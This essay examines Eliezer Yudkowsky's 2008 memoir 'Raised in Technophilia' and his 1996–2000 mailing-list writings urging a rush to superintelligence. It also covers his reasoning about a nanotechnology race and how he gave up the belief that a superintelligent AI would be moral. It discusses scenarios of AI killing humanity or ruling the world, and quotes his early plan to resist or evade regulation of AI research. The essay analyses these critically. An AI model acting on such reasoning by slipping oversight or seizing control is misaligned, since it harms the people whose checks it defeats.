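# Yudkowsky's "Raised in Technophilia" and His Early Enthusiasm for the Singularity

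## What the 2008 essay says

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) is a short autobiographical essay about how his childhood faith in technology led him to want smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, and why he did not at first change his plan when he noticed a risk of human extinction. Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI and rationality and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He now holds nearly the opposite of his teenage view. He has called for a total halt to AI development (Kris Yotam's wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*), and in September 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

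The essay appeared on 17 September 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts between 2006 and 2009. It is the third of twelve essays in the series "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", after "My Childhood Death Spiral" and "My Best and Worst Mistake". Rob Bensinger, who edited the 2015 ebook that collects the series, presents the series in the introduction, "Beginnings", as a last long illustration of how irrational belief works, drawn from Yudkowsky's own history. Yudkowsky says in "My Best and Worst Mistake" that he reached many of his views by luck and that his aim was to leave a trail so that others would not need the luck.

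In his early years, Yudkowsky used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, after which nobody can predict the future. (The ebook uses "intelligence explosion" instead.) Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology for building objects molecule by molecule. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, describes "assemblers" that could make almost anything out of common raw materials, including more assemblers. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's later term for an AI that its makers deliberately design to be benevolent to humans, and the plan he describes in the essay doesn't include one. At eleven he expected to work on nanotechnology. In 1996 he came across the idea of the Singularity and, according to *My Childhood Death Spiral*, also on Read the Sequences, immediately decided to spend his life bringing it about. Nanotechnology would be one of the tools that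 a greater intelligence produced.

### Pournelle's case against doom

Yudkowsky begins with his father's saying that if the present system had existed a hundred years ago, the government would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. The joke contains most of the technophile theory of regulation. Established trades lobby for restrictions, and the people who would have gained from the car never find out what they missed.

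He got the fuller version at nine, when he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* (1979). Pournelle was a science fiction writer who had worked in the aircraft industry. The book collects columns that, according to Fourmilab, first ran in the magazine *Galaxy* between 1974 and 1978. Pournelle was arguing against two bestsellers. In *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. *The Limits to Growth*, a study for a group of industrialists called the Club of Rome, used a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and resources to argue that growth had to stop. Pournelle called the resulting policy Zero-Growth and thought it would keep the developing countries poor permanently.

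His usual weapon was arithmetic. Ehrlich's book opened with the claim that four people starve to death in the time it takes to read the sentence. In *How Long to Doomsday?*, a chapter in Baen's online edition, Pournelle timed the sentence at four seconds, worked out that starvation would then have to cause about 60 percent of all deaths in the world, and put the real share at 5.5 percent. (His own numbers do not quite fit together. He gives the count as about a million out of 53 million deaths, which is nearer 2 percent.)

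The lead essay, Pournelle's *Survival with Style*, addresses the model's four dooms: famine, pollution, overcrowding and the exhaustion of raw materials. Pournelle argued that food is mainly a problem of storage, transport and fertiliser, all of which take energy. He also argued that industry can clean up its own pollution if it has enough energy, and that wealth, which takes energy too, lowers birth rates. The first three dooms therefore reduce to an energy shortage. Solar power satellites could end it, as could plants that exploit the temperature difference between warm and cold seawater. He proposed getting raw materials from asteroids. A ball of ore less than two kilometres across would yield all the main metals that the United States produced in 1967, and he counted at least 40,000 asteroids more than five kilometres across.

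One of the book's arguments is directly relevant to the essay. In *A Blueprint for Survival*, another chapter in Baen's edition, Pournelle wrote that space colonies have a visible price, while Zero-Growth looks free because its cost lies in "potential not used and goods not created".

### Three camps

Yudkowsky recalls growing up with a clear picture of who the good and bad people were. The good ones were the scientists and engineers, whose work had raised living standards and so made possible democracy, general education and the end of slavery. The bad ones were the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthesia in childbirth and steam engines: theologians longing for a perfect past, old politicians, threatened interest groups, and a large public that feared what it did not understand. He had special contempt for a third group, which he calls "pretenders to Deep Wisdom".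 They said that technology was fine under proper regulation, set up solemn committees, and waited for applause.

In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought the technophiles were right about a good deal. People feared vaccines and railways, but the fears mostly came to nothing and the benefits were enormous, which is a reason to doubt new fears about new machines. An official who approves a drug that deforms children will have to face those children and their parents, but one who delays a good drug for three years faces nobody, because the patients who died waiting did not know that it would have saved them. Drugs that no company developed because approval cost too much do not appear in any statistics. Officials who respond to blame will therefore keep erring towards delay, without any of them meaning harm. Yudkowsky quotes an estimate that delay in American drug approval kills several times more people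 than the screening saves. A committee could not easily do better by thinking harder, since it would have to see much further ahead than people can, and Yudkowsky asks whether a public debate about adopting fire would have helped. He also argues that if self-declared moderates were really balanced, they would say that technology has benefits as well as risks about as often as they say that it has risks as well as benefits.

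The argument has no way of dealing with a technology that could kill everyone. A record of feared inventions that turned out well can only come from cases in which someone survived to keep it. Older machines also had less power to do harm. Years after the essay appeared, a commenter called Emiya made this point with the example of an unsafe steam engine in 1800, which might start a fire and kill a few dozen people. At that scale, trying things and repairing what broke did limited harm. Weighing silent deaths against visible ones is a sound way to compare two policies as long as either would leave people alive to learn from the result.

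### The mistakes he names

Yudkowsky stands by his criticism of the technophobes, adding only that they were ordinary people, some of them competent, with a worldview that justified them. His mistake, he says, was to reason that because they were wrong, someone who avoided everything they did must be right. But there are many ways to be wrong about a technology, and avoiding one can lead to another. *My Best and Worst Mistake* describes the same habit in his thinking about AI. He had seen AI researchers give "intelligence" a shallow definition and then build a trivial program to satisfy it, so he refused to define the word at all. He also dismissed the field of AI because it had failed to deliver what was promised, and so missed the worthwhile mathematics in it.

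The middle camp harmed his thinking in a different way. He had learned to hear any mention of risk as either a bid for easy applause or the first move towards a ban, so he could not comfortably mention a risk himself. He was judging views by who held them instead of by the evidence, and accepting any slowdown in technology felt like joining people he despised.

Yudkowsky does not take back the contempt, though. In 2008 he still holds that looking for a middle way is usually a mistake and that the right answer is not a compromise with anything. On this view, someone can be very cautious about a particular technology without conceding anything to cautious people in general. That position is coherent, but some of his readers thought the three camps made it harder to hold. Brian Jaress commented that he had never thought of "technology" as one thing to approve or reject, and that it had always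 seemed plain to him that technology could be good overall and still include bad things. A reader who posts as wumpus asked why anyone should mistrust a person for saying that technology has risks and benefits when Yudkowsky agrees that it has both. Yudkowsky may often be right to suspect the speaker's motives, but those motives have no bearing on whether the statement is true.

Yudkowsky also describes a deeper error, an assumption he held without arguing for it. He writes that some teenagers think they are immortal and ride motorcycles, but he was so aware of his own mortality that he did not much want to learn to drive. He treated "The Future" as immortal instead, and assumed that it would arrive even if people died on the way to it.

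Yudkowsky is careful not to blame Pournelle for this, and the book supports him. He remembers its warning that away from Earth a single careless seal on a pressure suit will kill you, but as a boy he thought of that as something that happens to minor characters. Pournelle also gave starker warnings. In *A Blueprint for Survival*, he feared that his century might be the only one in which humanity could leave Earth, so that one generation could imprison all its descendants there. In *How Long to Doomsday?*, he wanted people to live on several worlds so that no single disaster could kill them all. A careful reader of the book would therefore have met the idea that the whole future could be lost. But Pournelle mostly feared too little technology, which may be why the young Yudkowsky, who was reading for hope, missed the idea.

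### The first crack

Yudkowsky thinks other technophiles first weakened his faith in technology, in 1997 or 1998. They were debating whether attack or defence would have the advantage once molecular nanotechnology existed, a subject he was also writing about at the time. Some of them expected defence to be easy and talked about impregnable walls made of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky had two replies. Nobody could secure computer networks, even though engineers can observe and control every bit in them, so he saw little hope of securing a world of programmable matter. And diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. Attack had been ahead of defence since 1945, and nanotechnology seemed unlikely to reverse that.

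He doesn't explain how to get from there to extinction. In the original post he says that the nanotechnology argument would need its own post, perhaps on a different blog. His commenters supplied some of the argument. Zubon imagined an assembler that copies itself every six minutes. At ten doublings an hour, there would be about a thousand copies after one hour, a million after two and a billion after three, which leaves regulators no time to act. Nick Tarleton thought a runaway accident was much less likely than a war, and that self-copying factories would let states fight on a larger scale than ever before. Lara Foster doubted both scenarios. She expected a smaller accident that would kill several thousand people, followed by heavy regulation, and she was more afraid of a self-improving AI.

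By the end of the original debate, Yudkowsky writes, he had noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at stake. The possibility had never come up before, and once it did he saw it immediately. When Carl Shulman asked in the comments about other dangers, Yudkowsky answered that he had noticed engineered plagues only after nanotechnology, and that neither nuclear nor robotic weapons had struck him as likely to kill everybody. It probably mattered that he reached this realization by finding holes in bad engineering arguments, which he was good at and proud of, and which he could do without sounding like a member of a committee.

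Yudkowsky responded well at first. He asked himself how he had missed something so obvious, and concluded that he must have been too attached to the benefits he expected and must have flinched from the thought of extinction. He should then have reexamined everything else he had concluded in the same frame of mind, but he did not call a "Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire", his phrase (from an old programmers' joke) for stopping everything to rethink it. Instead, he fitted the new fact into his thinking with as few changes as possible. He still wanted AI at full speed, but now so that it would arrive before nanotechnology rather than for the good it would do.

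The new argument makes some sense by itself. If nanotechnological weapons are coming regardless, and a superintelligence would be safe, then it is better to have the superintelligence first. But Yudkowsky took its safety for granted because he believed at the time that great intelligence brings morality with it. He had just caught himself overlooking an extinction risk in a technology he loved, yet he did not ask whether he was doing the same with superintelligence, which he loved more. He had also kept his plan after losing his original reason for it, which should have made him suspicious. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he concludes that what a person ends up doing matters more than the clever reason for doing it. That conclusion is partly comforting there, since some of his bad reasons had led him to study useful things, but it offers no comfort here.

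Yudkowsky insists that his younger self, "Eliezer1998", was no fool, and he finds that the frightening part. Eliezer1998 was skilled in what Yudkowsky calls Traditional Rationality, the ordinary good habits of a scientifically minded person. He knew that hypotheses must be testable and that rationalising is forbidden, but he did not know probability theory or the psychology of bias. Yudkowsky thinks that a single undue influence on his thinking was enough to cancel the protection of these habits. He ends the essay by saying that it took "a stronger boot to the head" before he fully saw the mistake.

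### A memoir ten years on

Yudkowsky wrote all of this from memory about a decade later, and he admits that this makes it unreliable. He qualifies the date of the crack in his technophilia with "I think" and says he does not really remember how he managed not to see the risk. Two days later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he calls memory fallible, "reconstructed each time we recall", and says he distrusts his attempts to piece together his old ideas with a modern mind. He also asks readers not to make him go back to his writings from that time, because it hurts too much.

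At least one detail in the essay looks like a slip. Yudkowsky describes Pournelle's book as partly a reply to Jeremy Rifkin's "so-called fourth law of thermodynamics", but the book came out in October 1979, and Rifkin and Howard (1980) made their case from thermodynamics in *Entropy* the following year. Pournelle added notes to a 1994 edition, but that is too late for a boy who turned nine in 1988. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* does rebut *Entropy*, as Bactra's page *Jeremy Rifkin* (1994) points out. Yudkowsky may have been recalling his childhood reading from memory and confused two favourite books, though this is a guess. His argument doesn't depend on the detail.

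Yudkowsky was also writing to teach, and a teacher who uses himself as the bad example has some reason to simplify the story. The essay quotes a thought from 1998 word for word, ten years later. The weight he gives to technophilia also shifts within the week. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* says that no amount of technophilia was his ultimate flaw, and that a higher standard of rigour would have saved him anyway. But he has little to gain from his central admission, that he saw the danger, correctly guessed why he had missed it, and carried on as before. People seldom invent such things about themselves. The essay is good evidence of how he understood his past in September 2008. Its claims that extinction was a new thought to him in 1997 or 1998, and that his plan stayed the same afterwards, need to be checked against what he was writing then.

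## What he wrote between 1996 and 2000

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced his web essay "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996 on the Extropians list, a mailing list of technological optimists where he argued his early views. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) describes the essay as an attempt to impress on readers how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be, and how futile it is to discuss life after the Singularity. The essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" is "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

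Those two ideas are hard to reconcile. If nobody can know what comes after the Singularity, nobody can know that it is worth hurrying towards without a separate reason to trust the minds that will be in charge. Yudkowsky had such a reason, but he was slow to examine it closely.

### The doubling argument

In the essay, Yudkowsky also argued that the Singularity was close. In his philosophical analysis *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) quotes the central passage and credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with setting out the same argument in 1985. Ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky put a version with numbers into a letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, and copied it to the list as *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996). He mentioned in passing that human history would end in less than thirty years. Yudkowsky wrote the letter because other members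 had talked about inviting this person to join them but had not done so.

The calculation starts from the observation that computers double in power every eighteen months. Researchers do the work behind each doubling, so Yudkowsky restated the rule as one doubling for every eighteen months of the researchers' own subjective time. Suppose that computers become good enough to do the research themselves. Every doubling then also doubles the speed at which the researchers think. The first doubling takes eighteen months by the calendar, the second takes nine, the third four and a half, and the infinite series has a finite sum:

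18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

In Yudkowsky's argument, computing power "goes to infinity" three years after computers match human researchers. To find the date, he estimated the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of 1996 at 10^12. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years at the ordinary rate, so computers would be as powerful as a brain in late 2021. Adding the three years gives his answer, "approximately 2025".

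The sum is correct, but it rests on some large assumptions. It assumes that a computer with the raw speed of a brain would also have the software to do a researcher's job. Chalmers thinks software is the main bottleneck, so hardware trends are a poor guide to dates. The argument also assumes that only thinking takes time. By the tenth doubling, the machines would have about 26 hours to design better chips, manufacture them and start running on them, and a factory doesn't speed up because its designers think faster. Making the estimate of the brain's speed ten times larger would also add five years. The infinity at the end is less of a problem than it looks. Chalmers points out that physics limits speed, but that the human brain is probably nowhere near those limits.

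Yudkowsky did not take the numbers very seriously. In the same letter he called the arguments "totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic, because bacteria in a dish also double at regular intervals but don't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think. According to Chalmers, he later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing either the date or the argument from hardware.

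Yudkowsky mentions no danger in either message. In the letter, he presents nanotechnology as a route to a "materialist Utopia", pleasant enough but much less powerful than technologies that enhance intelligence. The omission fits his 2008 recollection that extinction had not yet occurred to him, though one would not expect him to raise it in an announcement or a friendly letter to a stranger.

### "Breaker of Dreams"

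By 7 September 1998 Yudkowsky was writing openly about extinction. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) begins with how he found his cause. He had borrowed a book by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge from the library, and on page 47 he read that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down. Before that, he had wanted to upload his mind into a computer, walk through his favourite fictional worlds and build his own planet.

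He now thought that "Staring into the Singularity" had got large parts of the subject wrong, and he was bothered most by how well its philosophy had suited him. He had been sure that "the Powers will be ethical" ("Power" was his word for a mind far beyond any human one), and had concluded that he would survive and become a Power himself.

In 1998 he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would protect anyone. He thought they might take humans apart for spare atoms simply for efficiency, even if humans were no threat. He wrote that he was willing to accept a painful death as the only reward for his work, "for myself, for those I love, and for the entire human race".

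He still wanted to go ahead. He argued that humanity will certainly be gone in a billion years and that sooner or later some generation will have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so there is no point in putting it off. He thought it might not be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater, and that people might not die at all. He said that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by these probabilities as they varied between 0% and 90%. He considered this an advantage because it let him weigh the arguments calmly, without needing a particular conclusion.

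This is partly right, since people do reason badly about a question when they can't accept one of the answers. But Yudkowsky became calm by making the answer irrelevant to what he would do. If he would follow the same plan whether the chance of killing everyone was 5% or 85%, he had little reason to find out which figure was right, and even less to look for a way to reduce it. He also asks why anyone should delay, without considering the fairly obvious answer that a later generation might know better how to survive.

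### The race with nanotechnology

*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* doesn't mention nanotechnology, but four months later nanotechnology was central to Yudkowsky's case for speed. In *Re: Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) was answering Billy Brown, another member of the list, who had called him a pessimist. Yudkowsky had predicted that researchers at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, or the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the field, would naively publish their methods, and that someone would then reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of machines that consume everything to copy themselves. Brown replied that the people at Foresight had thought hard about preventing this.

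Their main idea was "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous ones. Yudkowsky called these a "pipe dream". He allowed that they might stop assemblers that had merely malfunctioned, but he thought machines designed as weapons would always win. He also did not think the threat of retaliation would keep the peace, as it had with nuclear weapons. In his view, nanotechnology was more destructive, could be developed with less visible warning, gave a bigger advantage to whoever struck first, and offered more to gain from its use. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to nanotechnology might therefore launch its missiles while it still could.

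Brown thought that even a full nuclear war would only set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, and that the Singularity would then come anyway. Yudkowsky doubted that humanity's chances would be any better the second time, since he guessed that the means to build nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet. He also asked that nobody on the list deliberately start a nuclear war. He wrote that the main hope was "a quick kill via AI", which he wanted to pursue as an open-source project on the scale of Linux.

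In March he gave dates for nanowar, seed AI and uploading. "Nanowar" was his word for a war fought with nanotechnology. A seed AI starts below human level and repeatedly redesigns itself to become smarter. Uploading moves a human mind into a computer, and the mind could become a Power that way. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes him as saying that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less".

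| Event | Earliest or most optimistic | Most realistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanowar | 2003 | before 2015 |
| Seed AI becomes superintelligent | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes the first Power | 2025 | 2040 |

By these figures, AI would arrive three years after nanotechnology if both came early, and at least five years after it on the realistic estimates, so a good outcome depended on someone speeding AI up. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the EA Forum, quotes more of the original message and describes the plan as a rush to build friendly AI. That description is too kind to Yudkowsky as he was in March 1999, because he gave the forecasts to explain why he was "not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept".

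Den Otter objected that Yudkowsky had the dangers the wrong way round. He argued that nanotechnology was fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a Power would be "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He considered any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat, because people could neither predict nor resist it. In his view, a rational person would move to Mars and do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

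Yudkowsky (1999) replied within hours under the same title. He put the chance of a successful escape to Mars at effectively zero. He argued that if only one person could ever become a Power, each candidate would have a tiny chance and everyone would have a reason to sabotage everyone else. He would choose a Power over goo, because there was a real chance that the Power would be benevolent, while the goo would certainly eat him. He concluded that "almost regardless" of how likely an AI was to be hostile, building one as fast as possible gave people the best chance of getting what they wanted.

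Yudkowsky shows that den Otter's escape plan, a private race to become a god, is a bad bet. He is less convincing on den Otter's worry, because he gives no reason to think that the AI would be safe. By the next day, as quoted by Brown (1999) in the same thread, he was calling humanity's treatment by the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip" and saying that this was still ten times better than all the other happy outcomes put together.

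In his reply, Brown agreed with Yudkowsky that AI should come sooner, but he did not share Yudkowsky's expectation of catastrophe. He thought humanity would probably survive advanced technology even without an early AI, and he could not see why a Power would care about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. He wanted to speed things up because more people would die the longer practical immortality took to arrive.

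### A plan and an institute

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned the race argument into a programme, which he continued to revise in 2000. He set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and said 2005 would be better. At the current rate of progress he expected AI in 2020, but he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology, which he thought had an even chance of arriving by 2010. If nobody intervened, he expected a war fought with nanotechnological weapons to end the world.

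Yudkowsky thought a private team could not move fast enough, so he wanted to start an industry. Volunteers would build an open-source AI framework, called Aicore, and a new programming language, Flare. Companies would adopt the framework because it made software cheaper to write and debug, and they would contribute their improvements back to the project. Aicore would then supply the methods for a true seed AI, which the project would run on rented supercomputers. A non-profit, the Singularity Institute, would coordinate the work. He estimated that it needed about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available to be sure of lasting three years.

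He also planned for opposition. He wrote that the easiest path would have "no interference from politicians", with the centres of technophobia "worrying about something else". He wanted his side to resist any attempt to regulate AI research, and to evade the rules if resistance failed. The project should keep copies of its work in several countries and be prepared to move to Australia or even China. If AI research were banned completely, the project might have to go underground, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code. But he insisted that supporters must not lie to the public. Introductory articles could leave out the more shocking parts, but readers who went on to the full story should not feel that the introduction had deceived them.

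This is the suspicion of regulators that he describes in the memoir, in its strongest form. The *Plan* also includes his father's joke about cars and the saddle industry, which he quotes while arguing that "doomsayers and slowsayers and Luddites always prove mistaken", because new jobs replace the old ones. Elsewhere in the *Plan*, he predicts that unregulated nanotechnology will destroy the world. He seems to have kept the general rule but treated nanotechnology as an exception, a danger that had to be outrun.

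The *Plan* has a section on what to do if nanotechnology comes before AI, which includes building self-sufficient space stations so that some of the species would survive. It also proposes designing a crude seed AI in advance, so that someone could run it on the powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. In *Re: No nanotech before AI* (July 2000), Yudkowsky conceded that nanotechnology might enter the economy gradually, with materials that cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram at first. But he expected that even cheap diamond would lead to better fighter jets, and that mass-produced nuclear weapons would follow soon after. He still thought the outlook would be much worse if nanotechnology came within five years and nobody had the crude AI ready.

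Two weeks later, on 27 July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the *Plan* he had written that he was "extremely reluctant" to act as a founder, because he lacked the personality for it and saw his job as building the AI. The new institute soon made much of the *Plan* obsolete. In a note he added to it, he explained that a private research team would now design the seed AI, perhaps without any industry or open-source project. By October the Institute was predicting an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

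### Why speed won

Yudkowsky's reasoning in 1999 comes down to a product of two probabilities, though he did not write it this way:

P(good outcome) = P(AI comes before nanowar) × P(the AI treats us well)

The formula leaves out the chance of surviving without AI, which he thought was small. He gave humanity a 30% chance of surviving and treated the second factor as a coin flip, so he put the first at about 60% at most. How to raise the total depends on which factor people can change.

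Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rushed project has a 60% chance of finishing before a nanowar and that its AI has a 50% chance of treating people well. The overall chance of success is then 30%. A slower, more careful project has only a 40% chance of finishing in time. If care makes no difference to how the AI behaves, the overall chance falls to 20%, and rushing is right. If care raises the chance that the AI treats people well to 90%, the overall chance is 36%, and rushing is wrong. The careful project is the better choice whenever its AI has more than a 75% chance of treating people well.

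So the argument for speed depends on the premise that care can't do much, which Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, put the chance of a good outcome from a Singularity between 10% and 60%. He said that if benevolent Powers were possible at all, it would be because nothing stood in the way of creating them, "not because we mounted a heroic effort". In his view, the goals of a sufficiently advanced mind might be the same whatever its makers did. He did give safety some thought. In January 1999 he had told Brown that keeping a seed AI sane was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things, and that he had already written down most of the major precautions. But on this view safety took little effort, and extra years would not improve it much.

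He thought slowing down was impossible anyway, because profit and idealism were both driving the technology forward and it would keep getting easier to build until a single person could do it. In January 2000 den Otter wrote that without hard data people must assume a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky (2000) replied on 9 January, "That's good enough for me!" and asked what had changed den Otter's mind.

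Two months later, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) began to question the premise. He still held that nobody could do anything if all advanced minds end up with the same goals. But if they don't, he wrote, it should be possible, "although, perhaps, nontrivial", to build a mind that just carries out the instructions it starts with. He imagined a "Sysop", an AI that would run the world much as an operating system runs a computer, giving everyone as much freedom as possible while stopping them from harming each other. In that case, the second factor depends on how well the AI's makers do their job.

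He went on comparing AI with uploading, and did not conclude that care might be worth some delay. Two days later in the same thread, Yudkowsky (2000) gave a Sysop at least a 30% chance of working and uploading no more than 0.1% for any given person, and told his opponents that nothing mattered except which number was larger. Den Otter asked where the 30% came from. In a reply of 18 March, Yudkowsky (2000) admitted that he had pulled it "out of thin air", but said he would defend a range of 10% to 70%. He argued that to go below 10%, someone would have to be more than 90% sure either that hostile goals would arise in any AI or that nobody could give an AI stable goals, and that nobody knew enough to be that sure.

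This overlooks the ordinary possibility that stable goals could be achievable and the programmers could still choose or specify them badly. Den Otter came close to saying so when he remarked that a self-improving AI would correct its own errors only "*if* you can get the basics right", to which Yudkowsky replied, "I'll answer for that."

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that when choosing what to do, only an action's effect on a probability matters, not the probability's absolute size. For two years he applied this rule to when AI would arrive, but hardly at all to how it would behave. This was consistent while he thought nobody could control AI's behaviour. By March 2000 he was no longer confident of that and should have applied the rule to behaviour too, but he was in as much of a hurry as before.

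The messages support the memoir's main point, that he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology and kept his plan when his reason for it changed. They also fit his date for the change, since he was writing about human extinction by September 1998 and about the race with nanotechnology by January 1999. But he had noticed the extinction risk from superintelligence too, although in 2008 he said he had noticed only one such risk and failed to look for another in superintelligence. He trusted the Powers to be ethical, for reasons he later gave up, but already doubted that their ethics would keep anyone alive. In September 1998, before he used the race to justify the hurry, he had considered that a superintelligence might kill everyone and decided that this was no reason to wait.

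## How he gave up the belief that a superintelligence would be moral

Yudkowsky was also in a hurry because he believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would do what is right. He traces this belief to his childhood. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls his parents telling him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence, usually when they were doing something ill-advised. When he argued against Judaism, they told him that logic has limits and that he would understand when he was older. He concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it.

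Someone later asked Yudkowsky how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, saying that being a good person takes wisdom, not intelligence. To Yudkowsky this sounded like his parents again. He reasoned that he had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem about when it pays to cooperate, to a chimpanzee. He therefore felt sure that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

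The chimpanzee example shows that a creature needs some intelligence to reason about ethics, but it doesn't show that intelligence is enough. People who reason their way to a better moral code usually care about others to begin with, and a machine might not.

Yudkowsky had already told part of this story in a mailing-list message of 29 December 2004, while warning that people's thinking drifts towards whatever questions their critics keep asking. He blamed his mistake on earlier arguments with his parents and "a number of annoying other people", and thought he would have been just as wrong without his critics on the Extropians list. His parents and the others had told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He still considered this false of humans, but arguing against it had prepared him to believe, mistakenly, that intelligence and morality are linked in AI too.

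### The 1997 argument

By 1997 he wanted a proof that someone should build a superintelligence, and he reconstructs his argument from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He starts by admitting that he does not know whether life has any meaning. If it has none, every outcome has a utility (a number for how good it is) of zero, so nothing anyone does makes a difference and he can ignore the possibility. If life does have a meaning, humans are still arguing about what it is, so the problem is probably too hard for them. A superintelligence could solve it, so someone should build one.

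As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is only a 10% chance that life has meaning, and that if it does, building a superintelligence is worth 50 and not building one is worth 20.

| | Build a superintelligence | Don't build one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life has meaning (10%) | 50 | 20 |
| Life has no meaning (90%) | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of each choice is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Building scores 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5, and not building scores 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2. If the chance that life has meaning is 90% instead of 10%, the scores are 45 and 18, so building still scores higher. The bottom row adds the same amount to both choices, so it never affects the decision.

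Yudkowsky also argued against people who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that they meant either that this was the right thing to do, which he saw no reason to believe, or that nothing was right, in which case they had no grounds for objecting.

A philosopher might have replied that nobody can get an "ought" out of pure logic, because every "ought" depends on an earlier one. Yudkowsky noticed that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since every cause depends on an earlier cause. He therefore grouped morality with existence and consciousness as three "hard problems" that humans lacked the concepts to solve, and thought the answer might need new physics. But the comparison shows at most that something is unexplained, which is no reason to expect that a superintelligence would discover a moral law.

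### Where it fails

The zeros matter less than Yudkowsky thought. If everything were enormously meaningful, but equally so, both boxes in the bottom row would hold 100 and the scores would be 95 and 92, still three apart. A row with equal entries never affects the comparison, whatever their value. He made this point himself in 2008, saying he had thought of utility as a kind of stuff, an amount of value the world contains. In decision theory, utility only represents what someone prefers and how strongly, so adding 100 to every entry changes nothing.

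Once utility means preference, the bottom row needs different numbers. Most people would rather go on living even if the universe has no purpose. If building a superintelligence kills them all in that case, the entry under "Build" might be −100. Building then scores 5 − 90 = −85 and not building scores 2, so the row he had crossed out determines which choice is better.

The 50 in the top row is doubtful too, because a superintelligence that discovered the meaning of life might not act on it. The young Yudkowsky thought that "should" compels any mind that works it out, and he assumed that this was what humans mean by "right". But a goal that motivates one mind need not motivate another. Someone who hears that a medicine saves children may pay for it because they already care about children, while a chess program given the same information will go on playing chess. His answer to the critics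 left out the possibility that the superintelligence would do something wrong.

Yudkowsky later adopted the opposite view. In a list of claims that the economist Caplan (2016) answered, he held that intelligence can serve any compact goal and rejected "moral internalism", roughly the view that anyone who sees what is right will be moved to do it. Caplan found the list full of jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

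In the comments on Overcoming Bias in 2008, a reader called Valter asked Yudkowsky why he had expected a single meaning of life to hold for everyone. Yudkowsky answered that the rightness of an action had seemed to him a fact like any other, though one no human could explain. He added that the mistake had looked respectable because philosophers spoke in the same way about the indescribable redness of red.

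### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had put the main objection to Yudkowsky at the time. In December 1998 Bostrom wrote on the Extropians list that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and argued that a superintelligence might recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. He wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival.

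Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". Some of his objections were good. He asked what would happen if the programmers chose the wrong values, or if two of the values conflicted. He also asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a rigid definition under which people had to live forever and could not even relieve their boredom. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for "*correct* answers, not a particular set of answers". When Bostrom said that people would want the AIs to be kind to them whether or not that was moral, Yudkowsky replied that making sure of this would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

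He had asked Bostrom to define "human" but did not define "correct" himself. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias, who had once shared his theory, explained that nobody can program a search for objective morality without first specifying what would count as finding it. Programmers who refuse to choose an AI's values therefore choose them anyway, probably without noticing.

### A small question

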